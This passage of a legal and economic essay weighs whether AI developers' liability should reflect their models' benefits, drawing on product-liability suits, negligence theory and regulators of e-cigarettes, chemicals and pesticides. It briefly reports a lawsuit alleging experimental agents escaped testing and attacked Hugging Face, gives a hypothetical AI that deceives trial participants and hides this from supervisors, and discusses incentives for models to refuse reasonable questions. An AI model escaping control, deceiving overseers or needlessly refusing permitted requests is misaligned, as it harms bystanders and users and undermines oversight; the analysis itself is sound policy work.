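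English judges have dealt with benefits more directly, under a 1987 law that implemented an older European directive with a similar test. In *Wilkes v. DePuy* (2016), the steel shaft of a patient's artificial hip broke about three years after surgery. In an earlier case about infected blood, the court had refused to consider whether the producer could have avoided the risk. Mr Justice Hickinbottom held that a product's benefits and the practicality of a safer design could both be relevant, and he found that the hip wasn't defective.

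*Gee v. DePuy* (2018) involved more than 300 patients with metal-on-metal artificial hips, which can shed debris into the surrounding tissue. Mrs Justice Andrews agreed that a court may consider a product's benefits in a suitable case. The patients lost because they hadn't proved that these hips were significantly worse than the ones surgeons would otherwise have used. That counterfactual baseline is stricter than the one many AI developers choose for their own models.

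In both cases, the patient who took the risk also stood to benefit. It doesn't follow that the owner of a hacked computer should expect less safety because the model that helped the hacker is useful to doctors. The directive refers to what the public at large can expect, so a court could consider bystanders' expectations as well as users'.

### Are chatbots products?

An American court has to decide whether a chatbot is a product before it can apply any of these tests to AI. In 1991, two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia lost their suit against its publisher. The court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, but suggested that software that doesn't work as intended might be one.

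A federal judge in Florida drew a similar line in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia alleged, among other defects, that the app didn't check users' ages or give them a way to exclude indecent content. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its characters' words, relying partly on its users' right to receive them. Of these defences, this one comes closest to citing user benefit, but the company presented access to the chatbot as a right, not as a benefit to weigh against a child's safety. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached a jury.

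More suits against OpenAI have followed. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, reports that a man with bipolar disorder alleges a chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. In October, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more cases in San Francisco, including one for the family of a 15-year-old from Lebanon. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026), the families are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

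A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is different because the victims were bystanders. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

| Case | Safeguard or conduct at issue | Main defence | Role of user benefit |
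|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character.AI | Age checks and content controls | Free speech, including users' right to receive it | Indirect; settled before trial |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Automatic end to conversations about self-harm | Misuse of ChatGPT and other causes of the death | Not decided |
| Florida State University shooting | Alleged encouragement of the gunman | No knowledge of the plan and no duty to warn | Not part of the reported defence |
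| California v. OpenAI | Testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Too early for a ruling | Could enter as "social utility" |

Companies have good reason to try these other defences before citing benefits. A ruling that a chatbot isn't a product, or didn't cause a death, ends the product liability claim. A company that argues from benefits has to disclose which safeguards it considered, what they would have cost and why it left them out.

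The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the first of these disputes by defining AI systems as products under federal law. Its design test largely follows section 2(b), so a developer would still have to justify leaving out the safeguard, not just the model as a whole. On a related question, Anthropic (2026) proposes in its June policy framework that complying with a federal safety regime shouldn't by itself protect a developer from liability under state law. A court could then find a safeguard inadequate even if the developer had met every federal requirement.

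### California's suit against OpenAI

Total benefits could matter most in a case that doesn't involve a defective product, California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A few days earlier, a group of nonprofits had filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI and four other developers.

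Under California's standard jury instructions on public nuisance, jurors consider whether the seriousness of the harm outweighs the social utility of the defendant's conduct. Some California courts make a similar comparison to decide whether a business practice is unfair. In either kind of case, OpenAI could therefore try to cite everything people do with its models as evidence of social utility.

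The state has partly anticipated this. It acknowledges in its complaint that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs, economic growth and better defences against cyberattacks, but says this can happen only if companies develop AI safely. It also says people who rely on internet-connected computers shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

Much will depend on which conduct the court weighs. Developing AI in general has enormous social utility, while the utility of running these tests without better containment is the time and money OpenAI saved. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental versions, so the benefits people already got from ChatGPT didn't depend on testing them that way. But safer tests might have delayed the release, and OpenAI could fairly count what its customers would have lost by waiting.

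## Should benefits to outsiders lower a developer's liability?

In the California case, OpenAI could cite the social utility of its work to argue that it did nothing unlawful. A developer that must pay for harm could make the more limited request to pay less because its model also helped other people. If a developer pays for all the harm it causes but receives only part of the benefit, it may withhold a model that would make society better off.

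The argument for lowering liability is strongest when the benefits go to people who buy nothing from the developer. It is much weaker for customers' gains, the ones developers usually cite, because a developer can charge customers for them. Even when outsiders do benefit, reducing damages makes injured people pay for other people's gains. Subsidies would avoid that, but critics of strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) doubt that governments could target them well enough.

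### When full liability blocks a good release

Let P be the developer's yearly profit from a release before it pays for any harm, C the gain to customers and their users after they have paid, E the external benefit, and H the expected harm to bystanders. If all four are measured against the situation without the release, society is better off when

P + C + E > H

A developer that pays for all the harm and can't change its prices will release the model only if P > H. It therefore withholds a worthwhile model whenever

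P < H < P + C + E

In the earlier example with ten clinic-software companies, P is $10 million, C is $55 million and H is $20 million. The developer can cover the harm by raising its prices. If it charged another $12 million, its customers would still be $43 million better off.

Higher prices can't solve the problem when the people who gain aren't customers. Suppose the chance of the $10 billion attack on the water supply is 1 in 125 a year, so H is $80 million, and early tuberculosis diagnoses spare other people $30 million worth of illness. The total benefit is $95 million, which is $15 million more than the harm. But the developer and its customers gain only $65 million between them, so no price would cover the damages. (In practice, the developer would run into trouble sooner, since it can't charge every customer the most that customer would pay.)

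The best-known estimate of how little innovators collect comes from the economist William Nordhaus, whose *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) concluded that they captured about 2% of the social value of their innovations. Nordhaus used data on productivity and profits across American non-farm businesses between 1948 and 2001, not on individual inventions. If companies had kept the savings from new technology, faster productivity growth should have produced unusually high profits. He found that companies kept only about 7% of the gain at first, and assumed that competition then eroded those profits by about 20% a year.

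The 2% is an average for a whole economy, and it depends on the assumed rate of erosion. The estimate also counts all productivity growth as innovation, including growth that came from public research. Most importantly, much of the other 98% went to buyers through lower prices. A developer that cites Nordhaus to argue for a discount is therefore mostly citing benefits to customers (C), not benefits to outsiders (E).

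Most of the claimed benefits of AI models, such as time saved for doctors, faster programming and the consumer surplus from chatbots, go to people who use the product. Project Glasswing, through which defenders fixed security flaws, is a better example of a benefit to outsiders.

### The case for a discount

In *Offsetting Risks*, the law professor Ariel Porat proposed a limited discount on damages. Suppose someone carelessly chooses an action with a 1 in 10 chance of causing a loss of 5,000, when the alternative had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a different loss of 4,000. The choice adds 500 − 400 = 100 to the expected harm. But if the 5,000 loss occurs, the injurer owes the full amount, an expected payment of 500. Porat would reduce the award to 1,000, so that the expected payment is also 100.

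Suppose a developer carelessly released a model with a weak filter against hacking. If the weak filter was expected to cause $50 million in harm from attacks but help defenders prevent $40 million in harm from others, the net harm would be $10 million. Under Porat's proposal, the developer would therefore pay 20% of the damages. The proposal covers only reductions in risk, so the developer couldn't also subtract the value of the time its model saved programmers.

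*Offsetting Benefits* (Porat and Posner, 2014) considers benefits more generally. In one of its examples, a driver rushing a sick passenger to hospital hits a pedestrian. If the pedestrian loses 100 and the passenger gains 80, the net cost to society is 20. The driver could pay the pedestrian only 20, or pay the full 100 and recover 80 from the passenger. Both give the driver the right incentive, but the first leaves the pedestrian 80 short unless the pedestrian can collect from the passenger.

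For AI, the second arrangement would mean identifying and billing everyone the technology helped avoid tuberculosis. A developer can collect from the clinics through its prices, but it has no practical way to collect from people who don't know that it helped them.

American courts consider benefits to outsiders when they decide whether someone is liable, but not when they set damages. A driver who hits one pedestrian while swerving to avoid another owes nothing if the swerve was justified, but otherwise owes full damages, even though the other pedestrian benefited. Porat (2011), in *Misalignments in Tort Law*, criticises cases in which courts consider different risks when they judge someone's care and when they award damages. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman replies that Porat misunderstands negligence, and that the supposed problems disappear when liability is understood on tort law's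 own terms. On one common view, tort law concerns what the injurer owes the injured person, so benefits to a stranger are irrelevant once the injurer is liable.

Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that still occurs, which amounts to a 100% discount. Under strict liability, it pays for that harm too, which discourages the activity itself. The usual economic theory therefore recommends strict liability when society wants injurers to do less of something. Keith Hylton argues in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008) that strict liability suits activities whose external risks far exceed their external benefits, while negligence suits activities for which the two roughly balance.

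This mainly explains existing law, but it gives a useful test. In the example with $80 million in expected harm, the external benefit is $30 million, so the test points towards strict liability. The clinics' savings don't affect the result because they aren't external.

### Why courts are reluctant

Porat and Posner think that courts should allow offsets more often, but that their general reluctance to do so is often justified.

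An offset can remove the incentive to be careful. Suppose the driver can choose between two equally fast routes to the hospital, a safe one and a crowded one that creates $50 of expected harm. The passenger gains $80 either way. If the driver can subtract the passenger's gain from any damages, the driver pays nothing on either route and has no reason to choose the safe one.

A full offset could also remove a developer's incentive to add a safeguard. Suppose a release brings outsiders $30 million in benefits, and a $1 million filter would cut the expected harm from $20 million to $2 million without reducing those benefits. With a full offset, the developer owes nothing with or without the filter. Leaving it out saves the developer $1 million but adds $18 million in expected harm, for a net loss to society of $17 million. A court could avoid this by allowing an offset only for harm that no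 reasonable safeguard would have prevented, but it would then have to investigate the developer's safeguards much as it does in a negligence case.

The benefit must also be one that would not have happened anyway. If an ambulance would have picked up the passenger, Porat and Posner would give the driver no credit. For an AI model, a jury would need to know what millions of people would have used instead, and what difference using the model made to others. Courts are better at judging benefits when there is one beneficiary and the amount is obvious. For example, if a contractor mistakenly sends a hospital $100 of a state's money, the hospital's gain cancels out the state's loss, and the state can ask the hospital to return the money.

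Finally, the injured people would pay for the discount. If a court cut damages by $30 million because of the tuberculosis diagnoses, the people whose water supply failed would receive $30 million less, even if they live nowhere near the clinics. In effect, the court would be taxing them for their injuries to subsidize AI development.

### Paying for benefits separately

The economist Steven Shavell (2018) argues that the right response to external benefits, in principle, is to keep strict liability and reward the benefits with a subsidy, because strict liability tends to reduce accidents more than negligence does. For example, a careful truck driver who takes a long scenic route puts more pedestrians at risk, but a court would be unlikely to call the detour negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would have to consider whether the view was worth the added danger.

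The table compares the options for the release with $80 million in expected harm and $30 million in external benefits. It assumes that the developer can raise its prices and that a court would consider the release reasonable.

| Rule | Expected damages from a release | Bystanders' unpaid losses | Does the release go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $80 million | None | No |
| Strict liability with an offset | $50 million | $30 million | Yes |
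| Strict liability with a $30 million subsidy | $80 million | None | Yes |
| Negligence | None | $80 million | Yes |

The subsidy also preserves the developer's incentive to add the $1 million filter, because each dollar of harm the filter prevents reduces what the developer owes by a dollar. Taxpayers pay for the subsidy, and someone still has to estimate the external benefit. But a government agency can base that estimate on several years of data from many hospitals, while a jury has only the evidence presented in one case.

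Prizes work similarly, with the advantage that the government can wait for results before paying. Patents are less suitable. They help an inventor collect C by letting it charge buyers more, but people who never buy the product still pay nothing for E. Safety research is a good candidate for public money because other developers can use a discovery without paying for it. The Institute for Law & AI suggests prizes and other subsidies for this reason.

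### Weil's case for making developers pay

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil applies this approach to AI. He argues that strict liability would correct developers' incentive to take risks at other people's expense. He accepts that AI may bring external benefits, but calls letting developers off for the harm they cause a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy". Such a subsidy would make sense only if liability reduced external benefits by more than it reduced external risks, and if governments had no better way to reward the benefits.

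Weil would also make developers pay punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that their system could have caused a catastrophe. A developer that causes $1 trillion in damage will go bankrupt long before it has paid, so the threat of a lawsuit afterwards can't deter it enough.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If the jury decides that using the system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

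Courts would resist an award 200 times the size of the actual harm, and they usually require proof of malice or recklessness. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change those rules. A harder problem is that the smaller accident may never happen. If there was only a 1 in 10 chance of an accident like the one in the drug trial, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Weil acknowledges that the method works badly when these smaller accidents are unlikely. He also proposes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so a developer would pay for risk as soon as it deployed the model.

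### Would developers become too cautious?

Ramakrishnan (2026) gives the fullest reply in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, which defends negligence as the main rule for AI. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes developers bear all of an activity's costs when they receive only some of its benefits. This matters especially for general-purpose models, whose benefits are likely to spread widely. A model that teaches programming very well will occasionally teach a future thief, and Ramakrishnan finds it implausible that the developer should pay for the theft just because it released such a model.

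Ramakrishnan's best point is that liability affects individual answers as well as releases. Suppose a user asks about safe doses of a common medicine. The answer is worth $5 to the user and has a 1 in 10 million chance of contributing to a death that a court would value at $13 million. The expected harm is $1.30, so society is better off if the model answers. But a developer that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra from the answer, and under strict liability it would save $1.30 in expected damages by having the model refuse. A general subsidy wouldn't change that choice. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answers would, and Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature would create one or that officials could run it.

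The example also shows that prices don't capture customers' benefits perfectly. Still, the person who gains here is a user, and users will cancel their subscriptions if a model refuses too many reasonable questions. Developers can also charge by use. The incentive to refuse is strongest when the gain goes to people other than the user, as when a volunteer asks for help testing software that millions of people depend on.

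Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability can make developers less careful about the largest disasters. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% chance of disaster, but a disaster would cause $5 trillion in damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had taken reasonable care. Weil's insurance requirement would help if insurers could estimate such risks and afford to cover them.

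According to Ramakrishnan, Weil claimed in a July 2026 paper that negligence law can't hold a developer liable when its model causes harm that current science can't predict or prevent, because no court could name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court took a similar view of medicines in 2014, when it held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

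If Ramakrishnan is right, a developer sued for negligence can properly cite external benefits to argue that its release was reasonable. But if the jury agrees, the victims receive nothing. In *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, Weil objects to negligence partly because it leaves third parties to bear risks that courts consider reasonable.

Other critics worry about innovation in general. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work* points out that COVID vaccines, rocket launches and internet communications were all developed under limited liability. A list of successes can't show how much the limits contributed, and governments may have granted the protection because they already thought these technologies were valuable.

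Childhood vaccines are a better comparison, because they protect people who never receive them and lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the market. Congress largely shielded the manufacturers from lawsuits and created a fund that, since 1988, has compensated people injured by these vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents per disease it protects against, pays for the fund, so injured children don't bear the cost of the manufacturers' lower liability.

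A tax on AI subscriptions, like the one on vaccines, could fund compensation for bystanders, but a careless developer would pay the same rate as a careful one. This matters less for vaccines because a regulator has to approve each one before anyone can sell it.

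## What proof do regulators require of benefits to an applicant's customers?

A vaccine maker must convince a regulator that its vaccine works before selling it. Makers of e-cigarettes, pesticides and some industrial chemicals also need permission, and their regulators weigh what customers would gain against the harm to other people. An AI developer makes much the same judgment about a release, but doesn't need anyone's approval to go ahead.

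These regulators rarely accept good sales or satisfied customers as proof of benefit. The more demanding ones ask how much better off customers would be with the product than with the next best one. But they don't always keep to their own standards. American regulators authorised fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes that helped smokers no more than tobacco-flavoured ones, the European Commission authorised a carcinogen without good data on the workers exposed to it, and a drug that failed its second trial stayed on the market for years.

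### Laws that count benefits and laws that don't

Under American pesticide law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must consider a pesticide's economic, social and environmental costs and benefits when it decides whether the risk is unreasonable. Since Congress amended the toxic chemicals law in 2016, however, EPA has had to decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering costs or other non-risk factors. It considers benefits only afterwards, when it chooses restrictions or grants temporary exemptions for critical uses that have no feasible safer alternative. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is closer to the toxic chemicals law, because benefits can influence the choice of safeguards but not the judgment about risk.

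Agencies that are allowed to count benefits still disagree about which ones to count. The longest dispute is over indirect benefits, which are gains that a rule produces in addition to its intended one. It concerns EPA's 2012 limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. EPA estimated that the limits would cost $9.6 billion a year and that the mercury reductions were worth only $4–6 million a year, partly because it could put a price on only a small part of mercury's harm. But the equipment that captures toxic metals also captures soot, and EPA estimated the total benefits at $37–90 billion a year. The estimated benefits therefore exceeded the costs only if the indirect benefits were counted.

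In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that EPA should have considered costs before it decided to regulate power plants, but the Court didn't settle whether indirect benefits count. EPA relied partly on them in 2016, refused to give them equal weight in 2020, and reversed itself again in 2023.

The current dispute is about stricter limits that EPA added in 2024 and repealed in February 2026. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) compares the agency's two analyses. In 2024, EPA expected compliance costs of $790 million between 2028 and 2037. It put the benefits at $390 million, of which $260 million came from less soot and ozone and $130 million from lower carbon emissions. All of these benefits were indirect, since EPA couldn't put a dollar value on the reduction in mercury. In 2026, it counted $670 million in savings for power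 companies and put no dollar value on any harm to health, although it expected the repeal to raise mercury emissions by 23% in 2030.

EPA justified the change by citing uncertainty, but a harm without a price counts as zero in the total. The omission may not have been necessary, because even if the repeal gave up the whole $390 million, the savings would be $280 million larger, before subtracting anything for the extra mercury. EPA was less cautious about benefits to customers. Its fact sheet *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) promised that Americans would see the $670 million as lower costs for heating, transport and farming, which assumes that power companies pass on everything they save. The 2012 limits remain in force, and Earthjustice (2026) has published a lawsuit challenging the repeal.

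Circular A-4, the White House's guide to regulatory analysis, is clearer about indirect benefits. Under the 2003 version, agencies should consider a rule's important side benefits and side risks as well as its direct effects. The Biden administration replaced that version in 2023, but the Trump administration restored it in early 2025, as *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* explains. Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still thinks the guide needs updating (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026).

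The choice of version affects distant benefits most. The 2023 guide discounted future gains by 2% a year, while the 2003 guide calls for results at both 3% and 7%. A medical discovery worth $100 million in ten years would count as $82 million under the newer guide, and as $74 million or $51 million under the older one.

A developer that followed the 2003 guide could count the software flaws that defenders fixed through Project Glasswing, but it would also have to count any help its release gave to careless competitors.

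### Does mango help more smokers quit?

Since 2009, American companies have needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new tobacco product. FDA extended the requirement to e-cigarettes in 2016. The agency must reject an application unless the company shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", as a federal appeals judge explains in an opinion (Smith, 2026). FDA considers the effect on the whole population, including whether tobacco users become more likely to stop and non-users more likely to start. A smoker who switches to a less harmful e-cigarette therefore counts in favour of the product, a teenager who takes up nicotine counts against it, and the pleasure adults get from its flavour doesn't count.

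In a 2024 national survey, 88% of young people who had vaped in the past month had used a flavoured product, and fruit was the most popular flavour. The FDA therefore asked makers of flavoured e-cigarettes to show that their products helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did. Tobacco-flavoured products were already available and attracted fewer teenagers, so a new flavour had to offer an extra benefit to justify its extra risk.

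Suppose 100,000 smokers try a mango e-cigarette and 15,000 of them give up cigarettes, but 13,000 would have done so with a tobacco-flavoured one. The mango flavour also leads 3,000 teenagers to start vaping. The flavour's incremental benefit is the 2,000 extra smokers who quit, fewer than the number of teenagers who started. The product's gross benefit is all 15,000, which a company could present as five smokers helped for every teenager harmed. The FDA used this distinction to decide which products companies could sell.

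The comparison can also understate a flavour's benefit. Some smokers may never try an e-cigarette that tastes of the tobacco they want to give up. A trial that gives volunteers both tobacco and other flavours will miss this benefit, because everyone in it has already agreed to vape. A study that followed smokers' own choices could detect it, though smokers who choose mango, for example, may differ from the others in ways that affect whether they quit. FDA generally accepts either a randomised trial or a study that follows the same people over time, provided it tests the company's own product.

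### What the Supreme Court decided

In September 2020, Triton Distribution and Vapetasia applied to sell flavoured e-cigarette liquids. They submitted existing research on e-cigarettes and plans for keeping the liquids away from young people. FDA rejected both applications in 2021, along with applications for more than a million other flavoured products. The companies said that FDA had changed its requirements after they applied, and a federal appeals court agreed. Tobacco Control Laws' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025) summarises the case.

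The Supreme Court unanimously sided with FDA on most points in April 2025. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the companies may have expected an easier standard, but that FDA hadn't improperly changed its position on scientific evidence or on comparing flavours (Roll Call, *Supreme Court backs FDA in flavored e-cigarette denials*, 2025). The court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether it mattered that FDA had ignored the companies' marketing plans.

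According to Courthouse News, Alito described FDA as an agency "feeling its way toward a final stance" that couldn't or wouldn't tell applicants precisely what to provide. The ruling therefore established only that FDA had been consistent enough to compare flavours, not that doing so was the best possible test.

Companies then argued that FDA should have published the test as a draft rule and invited comments before adopting it. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in June 2026. FDA Law Blog notes that the court relied on the Supreme Court's description of the public-health standard as "inherently comparative". In August, a different panel of the same court accepted the argument and overturned FDA's decisions in seven cases, according to Keller and Heckman's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* (2026). A week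 later, *9th Circuit Upholds FDA Ban Of E-Liquid Maker's Flavored Products* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit had upheld the comparison.

This litigation is about procedure, but applicants reasonably complain that a company can't design a two-year study around a comparison it learns about after applying. A regulator of AI that wanted proof of incremental benefit would have to say early which models counted as the alternatives, and update the list often enough to keep the comparison meaningful.

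### What the authorised products proved

By January 2025, FDA had authorised 30 tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes, four menthol ones and none that tasted of fruit, sweets or desserts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation*. The menthol products met the comparative test. In *Why is the FDA approving kid-friendly, fruit-flavored e-cigarettes?*, Perrone (2026) reports that NJOY and later Juul showed that smokers who used their menthol products were significantly more likely to quit or cut down than those who used tobacco flavours. FDA's explanation of the Juul decision ran to more than 90 pages and covered research on 50,000 people.

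In May 2026, FDA authorised its first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, mango and blueberry pods from a small company, Glas. FDA's *Director's Summary of Glas G2 Electronic Cigarette Products* (2026), published more than a month later, explains the decision in six pages. Glas had randomly assigned smokers to different flavours for three months, and found no statistically significant difference between the fruit and tobacco flavours in how many people switched completely to e-cigarettes or cut down on smoking.

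The FDA didn't publish the number of smokers in the trial, so readers can't tell whether the flavours were equally good or the trial was too small to show a difference. A trial would need about 2,000 smokers per flavour to have a good chance of distinguishing a 12% switching rate from a 15% one.

FDA relied on two other findings. Across all five flavours, 12–18% of smokers in the Glas trial had switched completely by the end of its three months. In published studies, fewer than 6% of smokers quit within 6 to 12 months with little or no help. The gap is impressive, since nobody in the trial had been planning to quit. But the volunteers had less time to relapse, and all of them had said they were open to trying e-cigarettes. A group of similar volunteers who got no e-cigarettes would have been a better comparison.

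FDA also found that the Glas device's age lock reduced the risk to young people so much that Glas didn't have to show any advantage over tobacco flavours. The device works only near a smartphone whose owner has proved with official identification that they are at least 21. In a test, none of 43 people under 21 could activate it, while 83–96% of 120 people aged 21 or over could.

This makes sense in principle. FDA explained that the benefit a company must prove depends on the risk, and a product that teenagers can't use needs less justification. An AI developer that checks its customers' identities could make a similar argument. But a test of 43 people is small. Even if 1 in 15 teenagers could defeat the lock, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 43 would. The test also didn't cover a teenager whose older brother leaves his phone in the room. FDA acknowledged some remaining uncertainty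 and added restrictions on advertising and sales.

FDA's cancer estimates are harder to follow. It expected 286 to 2,000 cancers per 100,000 lifetime users of Glas pods, which it described as 1.4–10% of the risk from cigarettes. Those percentages imply about 20,000 cancers per 100,000 smokers, but FDA put the figure at 10,000. If 10,000 is right, the riskiest pod carries a fifth of the cancer risk of cigarettes, rather than a tenth.

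All the pods also had a higher estimated cancer risk than the median e-cigarette FDA had already authorised, which was estimated to cause 264 cancers per 100,000 users. The riskiest Glas pod would add about 1,740 cancers per 100,000 people who would otherwise have used that median product. It would prevent 8,000 to 18,000 per 100,000 people who would otherwise have kept smoking, depending on which figure for cigarettes is correct. One smoker who switches only because of the new pod therefore offsets the added risk to roughly five to ten people who choose it over a safer e-cigarette. FDA may well be right that the benefits are larger, but it didn't estimate the size of either group in its explanation.

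Perrone reports that FDA's scientists authorised several of the flavours in February, that a senior official blocked them, and that the fruit flavours were approved in the FDA commissioner's last full week, after months of industry lobbying for looser rules. A regulator is more independent than a company judging its own product, but it can still be influenced by pressure. CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026) reports that FDA authorised a new Juul device with age verification in August.

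The FDA says it can suspend or withdraw the Glas authorisation if use among young people rises notably or the benefits no longer outweigh the risks. It is less clear whether the agency is willing to enforce the law. Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance* describes a July 2026 lawsuit over a new policy that, the plaintiffs allege, lets companies sell e-cigarettes without the required review.

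### Chromium trioxide and the customers' workshops

European chemicals law deals more directly with benefits to an applicant's customers. Chromium trioxide gives metal parts a hard, corrosion-resistant coating, but workers who breathe it in can get lung cancer. The EU bans its use without authorisation. When nobody can establish a safe level of exposure, the applicant must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative exists.

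A supplier can apply on behalf of its customers, so that hundreds of small plating workshops don't each have to prepare their own case. The supplier knows the chemical well, but the benefits and the exposure occur at its customers' sites. An AI developer is in a similar position when it justifies a release by what its customers do with the model.

A consortium of chromium trioxide suppliers and users submitted an application like this, and the European Commission granted an authorisation in December 2020. The European Parliament challenged the authorisation, and the EU's Court of Justice annulled most of it on April 20, 2023, in Case C-144/21. The annulled parts covered three broad categories of use and the preparation of mixtures for them, according to the European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025).

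The main gap was in the evidence about customers' workers. According to *Latest Regulatory News on Chrome VI*, by EcoMundo, a consultancy that advises companies on such applications, the information wasn't representative enough of the many workplaces that the application covered. A modern aircraft factory with enclosed tanks may expose its workers to far less chromium than a small workshop with poor ventilation does. If most of the measurements come from the cleaner sites, the average is a poor guide to exposure at the others. The developer in the invented example had the same problem with its evidence of benefits, because it surveyed only its ten most enthusiastic clinics.

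The Commission had attached monitoring duties to the authorisation, which would have produced some of the missing data later. The court still concluded that the Commission should have rejected the application, as CIRS's *EU General Court annuls authorization for chromium trioxide* explains. Large benefits couldn't justify the authorisation, because nobody can show that benefits outweigh a risk without knowing roughly how large the risk is.

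The court still let customers keep using the chemical for up to a year while the Commission made a new decision, because an abrupt ban would have stopped production at companies that had relied on the authorisation. The delay was probably sensible, but it also shows how hard it is to withdraw a product once other businesses depend on it, even when its supplier never had adequate proof.

Later applications have been narrower. In October 2024, for example, the European Commission authorised a single company, Ugitech, to use chromium trioxide for one purpose in Saint-Étienne (European Commission, 2024). A company applying for its own use can measure its workers' exposure and document its need for the chemical. But this can mean more paperwork, because every workshop that used to rely on its supplier's application may need its own. After the judgment, two lawyers, Mullier and Spangenberg (2023),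 asked in the subtitle of *REACH Authorisation* whether the system faced "Death by a Thousand Cuts".

### How Europe's economists cut down a claim

At the European Chemicals Agency, one committee assesses risks and another, the Committee for Socio-economic Analysis, assesses benefits. Applicants have to describe what they and their customers would do if the Commission refused authorisation, such as switching to another substance, importing finished parts, moving production abroad or closing. The benefit of authorisation is the loss it avoids. Outsiders can comment on whether alternatives exist, and the committee can question the applicant before giving its opinion to the Commission.

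Under its guidance, the committee generally counts only two years of an applicant's lost profit if a suitable alternative is available on the market, and four if there isn't one. Applicants tend to count all the profit they would lose over the whole authorisation period, but the committee assumes that other companies would take over the business and that the applicant's owners would eventually find another use for their money. It treats lost jobs similarly, because most workers find new ones.

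Suppose a plating company that makes €2 million a year applies for a 12-year authorisation and claims a benefit of €24 million. The committee would count €4 million if the company's customers could go to a competitor that uses a safer coating, or €8 million if they couldn't. Either figure may still exceed the expected cost of a few cases of cancer, but by much less than €24 million would.

These limits are crude. A specialised factory that closes might be worth nothing to anyone else, and a competitor could take longer than four years to replace it. But applying the same limits to everyone leaves less room for wishful thinking than letting each applicant choose its own period. AI models probably need a much shorter period, because rivals catch up quickly. In the earlier worked example, the incremental benefit of $1.5 billion a year adds up to $4.5 billion over three years, but only $750 million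 if rivals would offer an equally good model after six months.

### An insecticide that farmers bought anyway

EPA normally doesn't ask pesticide makers to submit proof that a farm pesticide works. It requires that proof for products that protect public health, such as disinfectants, but otherwise assumes that farmers won't keep buying something useless. EPA scientists found that this assumption could be wrong for soybeans.

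Neonicotinoids are insecticides that seed companies can apply to seeds before farmers plant them. The growing plant absorbs the chemical and becomes toxic to insects that eat it, and beekeepers worried that it was also harming bees. Myers and Hill (2014), in *Benefits of Neonicotinoid Seed Treatments to Soybean Production*, concluded that the treatments brought American soybean growers "negligible overall benefits". They wrote the memo for EPA, which was reviewing the safety of neonicotinoids and needed to know what benefits to weigh against the risks.

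Myers and Hill compared treated seeds with two alternatives: no insect control, and spraying the leaves when pests appeared. They reviewed published field trials and found that in most cases the treatment made no difference to yields compared with no insect control, according to Ohio State University Extension's *EPA Finds No Benefit with Neonicotinoid Seed Treatments* (2014). This is partly because the insecticide protects a soybean plant for only about three or four weeks after planting, and some of the main pests usually arrive later. Spraying the leaves worked at a similar cost to treating the seeds.

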